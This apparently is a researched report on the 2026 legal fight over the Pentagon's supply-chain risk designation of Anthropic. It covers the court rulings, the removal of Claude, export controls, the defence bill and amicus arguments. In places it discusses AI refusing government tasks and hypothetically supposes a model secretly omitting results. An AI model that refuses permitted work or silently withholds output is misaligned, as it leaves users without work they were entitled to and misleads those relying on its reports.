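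Hegseth rejected Anthropic's objections to the designation on 3 June, two weeks after the hearing, and Anthropic informed the court the next day. A second petition, No. 26-1162, apparently challenging that decision, was then added to the original, No. 26-1049. The court ordered another round of briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary, and the last was filed on 3 August.

The June decision made Anthropic's procedural claim harder to win. In May the company could still argue that Hegseth had excluded it without considering its side, but by September he had considered its side and rejected it.

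### Katsas's reading of section 4713

The court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

The definition in section 4713 covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product and thereby "deny" its function. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Katsas instead gave the verbs their dictionary meanings, reading "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

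On this reading, the statute can cover a supplier that is neither hostile nor secretive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes, quotes these passages in its report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic's ordinary safety training is enough to meet that definition. For example, the company trains Claude not to help make chemical weapons, which in the majority's terms means controlling the model's design so that it declines to perform a function. Katsas also described the broader training on Claude's constitution. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had said this training teaches the model to follow "a set of normative principles", such as respect for privacy and political freedom.

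This reading has a sensible basis. If an officer relies on Claude to list every known militia address and it leaves out two, the officer is in the same danger whether Claude's makers meant well or badly, so a law about risk could reasonably apply in both cases.

But OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, so the definition seems to cover almost every AI developer. A company's remaining protection is the statute's requirement that the secretary find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary makes both findings himself, and the majority thought that courts owed him "more deference" than usual on questions of national security.

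### Why the majority found enough evidence

Katsas found "ample support" for the designation in three facts. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

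Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority didn't dispute this but pointed out that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour in every new version. The Pentagon could refuse new versions, but the majority wrote that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That is a good answer to Dunbar's suggestion at the hearing, because a military that stopped updating its AI in 2026 would soon have a much worse system than its rivals.

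The evidence about restrictions shows that a developer's choices can hinder a government user, but not that Anthropic was likely to secretly build the two disputed limits into a military model. Those limits were only contract terms, and the refusals that the government cited in California came from commercial Claude, not Claude Gov.

The third fact is the question about Claude's role in a military operation, which the press linked to the raid on Caracas. Michael wrote that it had "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested to the D.C. Circuit that there had been a misunderstanding. The majority noted that press reports Anthropic itself had put into the record described the company as raising concerns with Palantir. But Michael had conceded that the contract allowed the use, and Amodei had said that Anthropic did not object, so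 any remaining doubts should have been fairly small.

The majority also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. It wrote that Hegseth had chosen a "clean break" over the delay and expense of "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. The difficulty is real, because the Pentagon controls what it installs on its own networks but would have to look much harder to find Claude inside the products of hundreds of suppliers. That does not explain why Hegseth could not have asked the main contractors to remove Claude before he invoked a national security statute. An order to remove Claude also requires someone to find it.

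### Notice and free speech

Hegseth had skipped the advance notice required by section 4713 by declaring the matter urgent. The majority held that any mistake in doing so was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth rejected the response in June. Because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could no longer show that the lack of an earlier hearing had hurt it.

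The reasoning is practical, since sending the case back would almost certainly have produced the same decision. But it gives an agency little reason to give notice before it decides. Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final, and an official who has publicly committed to a decision is less likely to be persuaded than one who hasn't yet decided. If a rejected appeal always makes up for the missing notice, a company can hardly ever win by objecting that it wasn't given any.

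Anthropic's due process claim failed for similar reasons. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair opportunity to object. The majority also accepted that the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after excluding it. Lin had found no such need, because the Pentagon decides when to install the next model.

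On free speech, the majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, which rests mostly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for restrictions on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in the $200 million awards in July 2025. Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted against the company only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term.

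The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", writing that such language "seldom provides a sound basis for judging" whether the government has acted lawfully. It also thought that Hegseth had mainly complained in the same post about how Anthropic did business and the access it denied the military. Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

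The chronology is good evidence that the Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's opinions. It is weaker evidence of whether the Pentagon excluded the company for the refusal or for the publicity around it, because Amodei refused in a public statement and the exclusion followed a day later. Michael's complaint that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" is also hard to describe as purely contractual.

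### Henderson's dissent

Henderson read the same definition and reached the opposite conclusion. Lawyers often interpret a general term at the end of a list by the specific ones before it. If a school bans "knives, guns or other dangerous items", few parents would think the rule covers peanuts, although peanuts can kill a pupil with an allergy. In section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson concluded that it means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

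She found support in the legislative history, which she thought showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". She did not think Congress had written the law to stop a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Henderson also objected to the consequences of the majority's "sterilized definition". Under it, she argued, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive. She argued that any company that replaces Anthropic would then have to accept Hegseth's terms or "risk being designated a national security threat".

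Henderson thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim and left it undecided. According to the Clearinghouse's summary of the case, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply-chain risk. This is evidently a slip for "did not", because every passage of the dissent that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote indicates the opposite.

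The text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it would have required malice elsewhere if it had wanted to. Another item, "extract data", need not be malicious either. But Henderson has the better account of the law's purpose. Anthropic cited Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE as examples of what prompted the law, and a statute written with them in mind is an odd tool for a disagreement over terms of use. Frazier (2026) made a similar point in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published in Lawfare. He criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats, though he accepted that legislative history does not settle a case by itself.

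### The two courts compared

The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, the narrower statute, but that those conclusions did not control a case under the 2018 act. Still, the two courts' disagreement went beyond the wording of the two laws.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
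| **Statute** | Section 3252 is aimed at an adversary's covert acts, and Anthropic stated its limits openly. | Section 4713 covers anyone who controls a product so as to deny a function, whatever the motive. | Mainly the law |
| **Record** | The file is slim, the government's reasons changed, and nothing concrete points to sabotage. | The file gives "ample support", partly through Anthropic's own account of its training. | Both |
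| **Deference** | The designation fails even under "maximum deference". | Weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. | Mainly the judges |
| **Speech** | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it and for explaining its limits. | The Pentagon reacted to the refusal of a contract term. | Mainly the judges |
| **Procedure** | Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and the government's errors were not harmless. | A hearing afterwards was enough, and any error was harmless. | Both |

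The two courts read the record differently partly because they were looking for different things in it. Lin looked for a reason to expect a secret attack and found none. The majority needed only a reason to think that Claude might decline a task, and it found one in Anthropic's own descriptions of its training. Both courts accepted that the company cannot access a deployed model and that it shapes the next version.

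Lin and the majority differed more sharply over whether to believe the Pentagon. Lin thought the government had probably hidden its real reason, because it had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. The majority saw an ordinary sequence of events in which talks failed and the Pentagon then acted on a risk. The formal rules on deference do not explain this disagreement, because Lin said she would have reached the same result even under the standard most generous to the government.

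The conflict is clearest on free speech, where both courts applied the same amendment and read the same post by Hegseth. Lin counted Anthropic's private explanations of its limits as protected speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority treated the refusal as a business decision. The burden of proof then made a large practical difference, because once Lin had found that speech was a substantial motive, the burden passed to the government, which could not meet it. The D.C. Circuit majority saw no causal link, so the burden stayed with Anthropic.

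Lin was also judging Trump's order, which applied to agencies that had no contract dispute with Anthropic and no national security role, and Hegseth's ban, which covered companies' private dealings. Someone could accept the majority's view of the Pentagon's exclusion and still think those measures punished Anthropic for its opinions.

The rules on procedure differed too, but Anthropic lost on this point under the statute that gives suppliers more protection. The judges' different views of urgency and later hearings explain much of the difference between the rulings. Lin thought better information might have changed Hegseth's mind, while the majority thought an earlier hearing would have achieved nothing more.

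### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same panel or en banc, meaning by all the active judges of the court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments in the petition:

- **The statute.** The majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.
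- **The missing notice.** Hegseth invoked urgency in "a single conclusory sentence", and the majority was wrong to treat the omission as harmless.
- **Due process.** Earlier D.C. Circuit decisions require a hearing before a national security designation unless the government shows a particular need to wait. Anthropic complained that it had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".
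- **Free speech.** The majority found no retaliation despite the Pentagon's own words, whereas Lin had found direct evidence of it in the parallel case.

The due process argument looks best suited to a rehearing. Full courts take cases partly to keep their decisions consistent, and in 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the State Department should normally hear from an alleged terrorist organisation before designating it. The majority would presumably reply that the Pentagon had to act quickly and that Anthropic got its hearing soon afterwards. The free speech argument is more difficult, because the full court would have to take a different view of the evidence.

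Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the petition later in October, as did former national security officials and Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

Morse (2026) forecast in the Lawfare article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. Democratic presidents appointed most of the court's active judges, which also helps Anthropic, and Henderson's dissent shows that a Republican appointee objects to the ruling too.

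There are reasons to be less confident of a rehearing. Appeals courts grant very few of these petitions, and the count of three reversals in eight years leaves out the similar requests the court turned down. The disagreement with Lin is also a weaker argument than it sounds, because she was applying a different statute and the majority took care not to contradict her on it. Some judges who dislike the ruling may prefer to leave it to the Supreme Court, particularly when it concerns military technology. But no other appeals court can hear a section 4713 case, so if the full court declines, only the Supreme Court or Congress can correct the panel's reading. That is probably a better reason to expect a rehearing than the three reversals.

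The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and no decision had been reported by early December. Granting it would normally cancel the panel's judgment. The designation would remain in force until the full court ruled, though, unless the judges also granted the stay that the panel refused in April.

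## March to December 2026: dealings between Anthropic and the government after the designation

While the two lawsuits went on, different parts of the government treated Anthropic very differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that at least five agencies were deploying or testing Claude in February, when Trump ordered every agency to stop using it. The Pentagon then spent seven months removing Claude. Judge Lin's injunction allowed civilian agencies to keep using it, and by April Anthropic was briefing officials on a new model.

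When the D.C. Circuit refused a stay in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He wrote that the military needed "full access to Anthropic's models" if its sensitive systems contained them. But the Pentagon was already removing the models by then.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems

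The order of 5 March gave the Pentagon 180 days, until about 1 September, to complete the removal. Lin's injunction did not stop the removal, because it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. In late April the law firm Jones Walker found that the removal was continuing on the same timetable and that the Pentagon was also cancelling contracts.

Replacing one language model with another can be difficult because developers build software around a particular model's behavior. Suppose an officer asks a targeting program, in plain English, for every radar site photographed between 3 and 9 June, and the model turns the question into a database search. If a new model writes the day before the month and the database expects the reverse, the program may search from 6 March to 6 September and show no error. To find such faults, someone has to run the old tasks through the new model, and on a classified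 network that person needs a security clearance.

In early June, more than halfway through the 180 days, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said everything on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago".

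The department therefore missed its own deadline by a few weeks but was on track to meet the 30 September date its lawyer had given Lin. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven.

Michael named OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as replacements on Maven. He said that users who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic", and that Grok was "way faster than both of them". He had good reason to describe the change as a success, and the comparison was probably unfair. The Pentagon is unlikely to have installed new versions of Claude while removing old ones, so users were presumably comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude. Still, the military was fighting a war during much of the change, and no operation is reported to have failed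 because of it.

He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind its rivals. That is a sensible reason to add suppliers, but it doesn't justify excluding Anthropic, since the Pentagon could have kept Claude while adding ChatGPT and Grok.

One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed the platform, which did not let users build agents, connect it to other software or use it inside their email. Claude had never been on GenAI.mil, so the comparison is a weak measure of what the Pentagon lost. A better-equipped platform running ChatGPT might close most of the gap.

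### Mythos

In April Anthropic began briefing the government on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Agencies could use such a model to find holes in their own systems before an enemy did, and they had to prepare for hostile governments and criminals having something similar. On 17 April, nine days after the D.C. Circuit refused the stay, Anthropic held talks with the White House.

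News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA were using Mythos. NASA, a civilian agency, had taken steps to obey Trump's order, but it could use Mythos because the injunction had since barred it from carrying the order out.

Hegseth had formally found that national security required excluding Anthropic, and that the matter was too urgent for 30 days' notice. If the reports are right, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using the company's newest model within weeks. The 180-day phase-out does not really explain this, because it was meant to give the department time to remove products it already had.

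Lin later treated the government's discussions about Mythos as one sign that it did not believe its own warnings of sabotage. The government could reasonably answer that some jobs require more trust in a model than others. When a model reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can check the report by reproducing the flaw. If the model secretly left out some flaws, the agency would be no worse off than before, provided it kept using its other tools. An officer reading an intelligence summary has no comparable way to notice that something is missing.

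But this answer creates a problem for the designation, because it implies that the Pentagon can judge each use of Anthropic's models separately, allowing the uses it can check and refusing the others. Hegseth had decided against judging uses case by case, and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted his preference for a "clean break". The reported use at the National Security Agency suggests that somebody in the department was doing so anyway.

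### The export-control order of June

On 12 June the Commerce Department, which had no part in the Pentagon dispute, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

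The order probably disrupted ordinary customers more in those 19 days than the designation ever had. Hospitals and banks with no defence business could ignore Hegseth's letters, but they could not use a model that Anthropic had withdrawn.

The two measures also rested on nearly opposite concerns. The Pentagon complained that Claude might refuse to do something the military needed. Export controls are meant to keep a capable technology away from the wrong people, and there would be little reason to impose them on a model that refused too much. An official could hold both views, since the same model can be too dangerous for general release and too restricted for a command system. But neither view supports the other, and the June order is not evidence that Anthropic might sabotage a military model.

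OpenAI also limited the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, which is evidence against seeing the order as another punishment for Anthropic's stand in February. Anthropic, however, received an order rather than a request. An executive order issued the same month had called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's article concluded that the government had ended up with a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders cannot easily compare how it treated the two companies.

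### "We trust Anthropic"

By early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was defending Anthropic, telling Axios that it was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". A day later, Michael wrote on X that the Pentagon and the defence industry still classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

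Michael was right about the law. Lin had set aside the designation under section 3252 on 27 August, but the one under section 4713 was still in force, and a commerce secretary has no power to lift it. In an onstage interview at a defence industry conference the following week, Michael accused Anthropic of choosing a favourable court in California and called the Washington case "the more important one", Vincent reported. The accusation is weak, because Anthropic sued in the district where it has its headquarters. He was more accurate about the Washington court, which he called a "national security-oriented forum" about two weeks before it ruled for the Pentagon.

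Lutnick's remark was especially awkward for the government because its remaining argument in California had been that it could no longer trust Anthropic, and a cabinet member was now saying that it could. "Back on the right side" also sounds more like a comment on the company's relations with the administration than a description of a supplier that has stopped being a technical danger. However, he may have been thinking of the June order, which came from his own department, rather than the Pentagon's complaint.

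On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling and with the removal of Claude almost complete, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The six companies taking part are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December, Reuters reported, the White House said all six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

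The Pentagon's designation stayed in place throughout. The audits could still matter to the dispute, because the Pentagon's best argument was that it could not know what Anthropic had trained into a model. An independent auditor with access to the company's training records might be able to tell the Pentagon. Whether auditors will examine those records depends largely on the standards, and checking only that a safety team exists would not answer the Pentagon's argument.

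### Effects on business

The best evidence of harm to Anthropic comes from the first weeks, when more than a hundred worried customers contacted the company and three large deals collapsed. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also abandoned an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute.

The larger figures were forecasts. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote in February that Anthropic appeared to be on course to lose billions of dollars in potential revenue. Krishna Rao's estimate for the California court, of up to several billion dollars for 2026, depended on how broadly customers read the measures. Within weeks the government had said in court that contractors could use Claude for unrelated work, and Lin had blocked the ban that frightened ordinary businesses. Customers then had much less reason to read the measures broadly, so losses have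 probably not reached the upper end of Rao's range.

Anthropic's revenue was growing in the spring and summer, according to reports that the government cited to Lin. This is good evidence that the designation did not cripple the company, but it shows little about how much business Anthropic lost because of it, since a company can lose large contracts and still grow. A proper estimate would require comparing Anthropic's sales to defence contractors and cautious public bodies with its sales to similar customers who had no ties to the Pentagon.

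Other companies were affected too. Within days of Hegseth's post, a partner at J2 Ventures, an investor in defence start-ups, told CNBC that ten of the firm's companies had "backed off" Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). He said most of them had large defence contracts and were therefore "very strict" in interpreting the Pentagon's requirements. Lockheed Martin also planned to use other models but expected only "minimal impacts" (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk 'effective immediately'*). Switching may be harder for a start-up that has built its whole product around one model than for a company of Lockheed's size, which can keep several suppliers and a legal department.

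Even a contractor that has never bought Claude may have to prove that its software doesn't use it. A contractor might have 60 software suppliers, any of which could send text to Claude in the background. If it takes three hours to question each supplier, read the reply and have a lawyer approve it, the checks would take 180 hours, or more than a month of one person's time. The contractor would then have to do the same for its subcontractors, and start again whenever a supplier changes models.

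CCIA called the D.C. Circuit's ruling a "troubling precedent for defense contractors" and warned that it creates uncertainty for commercial technology firms that want to work on national security. A firm that sells mostly to civilians might reasonably wonder whether a Pentagon contract is worth the risk of a public label if it later disagrees about terms. But the eight companies that signed with the Pentagon on 1 May did so two months after Anthropic was labelled. The label did not deter the largest suppliers, at least, perhaps because they had already agreed to the terms that Anthropic refused.

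### The defence bill

Congress first considered a remedy in March, when Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act, one of the laws Hegseth had threatened to use. The amendment would have forbidden agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The wording fit Anthropic's limit on surveillance of Americans better than its limit on weapons, which the military would mostly use against foreigners.

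A more direct proposal is to put the protection into the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Language in the bill for the 2027 fiscal year would bar the Pentagon from designating a US company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill is a natural place for this protection because Congress created the section 3252 power in an earlier version of the act.

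How much this would have helped Anthropic depends on what a court took the Pentagon's reason to be. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Under the new language, that finding would count against the Pentagon. But the majority also held that Anthropic's ordinary safety training made the company a risk. A future secretary could cite only the training, leave the contract out of the file and let the company try to prove that the refusal was the real reason. Anthropic would have had Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February as evidence, but a more careful official would not issue an ultimatum.

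The House version also contains a section that would let the Pentagon ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). The Pentagon can have clear power to remove a product from its own networks without also having the power to label the maker a danger during a contract dispute. The first power makes the second less necessary, because an official who can remove a platform directly has less excuse for invoking a law against sabotage. The Senate version addresses Michael's complaint about relying on one model by requiring competition for AI contracts and guarding against dependence on a single vendor. Field saw efforts to check the Pentagon's power in both versions, after a year of arguments over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers.

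The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, MeriTalk reported. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed the bill by mid-October, but in the Senate only the armed services committee had done so. On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026).

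The two chambers still have to agree on one text, pass it and send it to Trump, and negotiators can drop the designation language at any point before then. That language would help Anthropic directly only if it covered existing designations. If it covered only future ones, it would protect companies that later refuse "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would still have to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

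## The argument over who should set limits on military AI

The defence bill's language on designations would protect a company that turns down the Pentagon's terms, but it does not settle who should decide what the military does with AI. Much of the argument over that question took place in amicus briefs, in which outsiders give a court their views on a case. Almost all the amicus briefs in the two lawsuits supported Anthropic, though for reasons that sometimes conflict. Free-market groups defended a supplier's right to choose its terms, while Catholic theologians thought autonomous weapons were wrong under any contract.

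### Elected officials and the "private veto"

Hegseth and Michael held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, defended that view in the only outside brief filed for the government in Washington. O'Neill (2026) wrote in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that decisions about war must stay with "constitutionally accountable officials". Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary of defence, and Congress controls the budget, but the public has no comparable way to remove Amodei.

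The accountability argument does not depend on Amodei being wrong. The next supplier's chief executive might oppose arming a particular ally and write a contract that bars the military from using the company's model to plan deliveries there. Many people who admire Anthropic's limits would be appalled, but they would need a principle that allows one restriction and forbids the other, and the accountability argument applies equally to both.

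AFPI does not think companies have to work for the military. After the California ruling, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He also argued that a supplier can create a risk without intending sabotage, because commanders have to plan for the possibility that it will withhold or change its technology.

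The best reply is that accountable officials had agreed to Anthropic's limits and used Claude on those terms. If they later regret a contract, they can end it and buy something else. "Veto" also suggests a power to stop an operation, which Anthropic did not have. It could refuse to supply new models, which gave it leverage while the military depended on Claude, but the Pentagon had chosen to rely on one supplier.

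Accountability also depends on people finding out what officials have done. The Pentagon has not published its agreements with the eight companies that signed in May, and it had not released its findings on the Minab strike when Americans voted in November. Voters therefore had little information for judging the military's use of AI. This weakens the claim that elections already control these decisions, though it does not give Amodei the right to make them instead.

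AI may weaken another check on the executive. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out, soldiers and civil servants have their own values and a duty to obey the law, and they lack many of the president's legal protections. They therefore have good reasons to resist abuses. If a surveillance programme needs 2,000 analysts, any of them might refuse to take part or go to Congress. If a model does the analysis, the programme may need only a dozen people.

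### The comparison with arms makers

A company that builds missiles does not choose the military's targets, which raises the question of why a software company should have more say. The comparison holds fairly well for a copy of Claude already running on a classified network. Anthropic cannot reach or change that copy, just as a missile maker cannot reach or change a missile it has delivered. Neither company knows the battlefield better than the commander, who needs to be able to rely on both products.

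Arms makers keep some control after a sale, usually through intellectual property. Trope (2026) explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it the rights to modify and upgrade AI systems, with or without the contractors' help. A supplier that keeps those rights can limit how the military changes a product for years, but this doesn't give the supplier control over which targets an officer attacks.

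The comparison fails mainly because a missile has one job, which its maker accepted by selling it. The government normally sets the requirements and tests the weapon against them. Claude began as a general commercial product, and the same model can summarise a maintenance manual or help to profile a million people. A supplier that wants to sell it only for the first purpose has to say so in the contract, while a missile maker needs no clause to keep its product from being used for mass surveillance.

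A truck is a closer comparison. If the manufacturer rates a truck for five tonnes and the army loads it with eight, the manufacturer can disclaim responsibility for the broken axle but would not normally claim a right to forbid the journey. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare resembles the load rating because it is based on what the product can do reliably, but Anthropic prohibits the use, while the truck maker would only warn against it. The surveillance limit has no equivalent in this comparison, since Anthropic would object to mass surveillance even if Claude did it perfectly.

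The government's lawyer told Judge Lin that soldiers can take a rifle apart but cannot inspect a frontier model in the same way. That gives the buyer more reason to worry about what the maker has put into the model, and also more reason to listen when the maker warns that the model is unreliable.

### Refusal without punishment

Four trade associations thought military AI should be compared with ordinary commercial technology. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they noted that since 1994 Congress has required agencies to buy commercially available products as far as practicable. Such purchases traditionally use commercial terms, with additions mainly where the law requires them. The associations argued that no procurement law lets the Pentagon turn a disagreement over those terms into a supply-chain designation. Even formal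 debarment, the usual way to exclude a contractor, may not be used as punishment.

The associations had their own interest in the dispute, because many of their members use Claude in military work. They wrote that contractors now had to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract". Contractors often cannot tell which lines of their code Claude helped write. The Pentagon could fairly argue that terms written for office software do not suit a targeting system. That would be a reason to negotiate different terms or buy another product, and the associations did not dispute its right to do either.

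Several other groups drew the same line between declining to buy and punishing:

- The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, conceded that the government may refuse to contract with a company that cannot meet its terms. It objected to the boycott across the whole government.
- Former judges appointed by both parties wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", as quoted by KVIA, a Texas television station.
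- Former senior national security officials said the Pentagon could choose a different product but could not punish a company for its "conscientious beliefs", according to an extract published by the Society for the Rule of Law.
- Microsoft and 22 former senior military officials, including past secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, also asked a court to block the designation, Newsday reported.

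In a separate letter quoted by Gizmodo, signatories including the former CIA director Michael Hayden argued that the designation power exists to deal with companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow".

Five free-speech groups, including EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute, went further in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), arguing that Anthropic's choices about how Claude responds are protected speech. On this view, the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic change what Claude expresses. This does not fit the facts very well, because the two limits were terms of a contract and had not been built into the model. The argument could also protect too much, since a developer might use it to challenge a law requiring models to refuse certain requests.

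The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, made a narrower case in its brief. The co-signatories included Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Hwang and Roland (2026) summarise the brief in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. The signatories accepted that the Pentagon has substantial power to exclude risky suppliers, and they asked the court to preserve that power. But they argued that the Pentagon must first make the findings Congress required, especially that no less intrusive measure would work. This position should appeal to people who dislike both Anthropic's limits and Hegseth's methods, but it offers a supplier only modest protection, since a secretary could complete every step and still exclude the company.

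Replacing a supplier takes time, as the slow removal of Claude showed, and this is a practical difficulty for all these groups. If a supplier could withdraw at once, its right to refuse would come close to the veto that AFPI fears. The obvious solution is for the supplier to keep providing the product on the old terms until the customer has switched to another. Amodei had publicly promised to "enable a smooth transition to another provider".

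It can also be hard to tell whether the government is declining to buy from a company or punishing it. A useful test is whether a measure helped to remove Claude from military systems. Taking it out of Maven plainly did, but Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic did not. The designation under section 4713 is harder to classify because it applied to Claude inside other companies' products, which cancelling Anthropic's own contracts would not have done, but also publicly labelled the company a security risk.

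Even a perfectly protected right to refuse would do little for the people Anthropic said it was worried about. If an agency wants to profile Americans using purchased data, Anthropic's refusal doesn't protect them unless the other suppliers also refuse or their contracts prevent the profiling.

### The developer's duty

Anthropic argued that it knows how its models fail and should not supply them for uses it considers unsafe or contrary to democratic values. Fourteen scholars, writing as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), supported its refusal, starting from the principle that a use can be technically possible and legal and still be wrong.

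On surveillance, the scholars relied partly on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest and most local body competent to make a decision should make it. Mass surveillance gives the power to watch and judge people to a distant authority that knows little about their lives. They accepted that privacy is not an absolute right, but thought that mass surveillance by the military would clearly violate human dignity.

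Their argument about weapons comes from the Catholic doctrine of just war. A person has to judge whether a particular use of force is proportionate to its military purpose and respects the immunity of noncombatants. The scholars called such judgements "prudential—not mere pattern matching", so they would oppose lethal autonomous weapons even if the weapons were perfectly reliable. Anthropic objects only to those that are not reliable enough. On reliability, the scholars compared the Pentagon's plans with the standard at the self-driving car company Waymo, which they said expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers.

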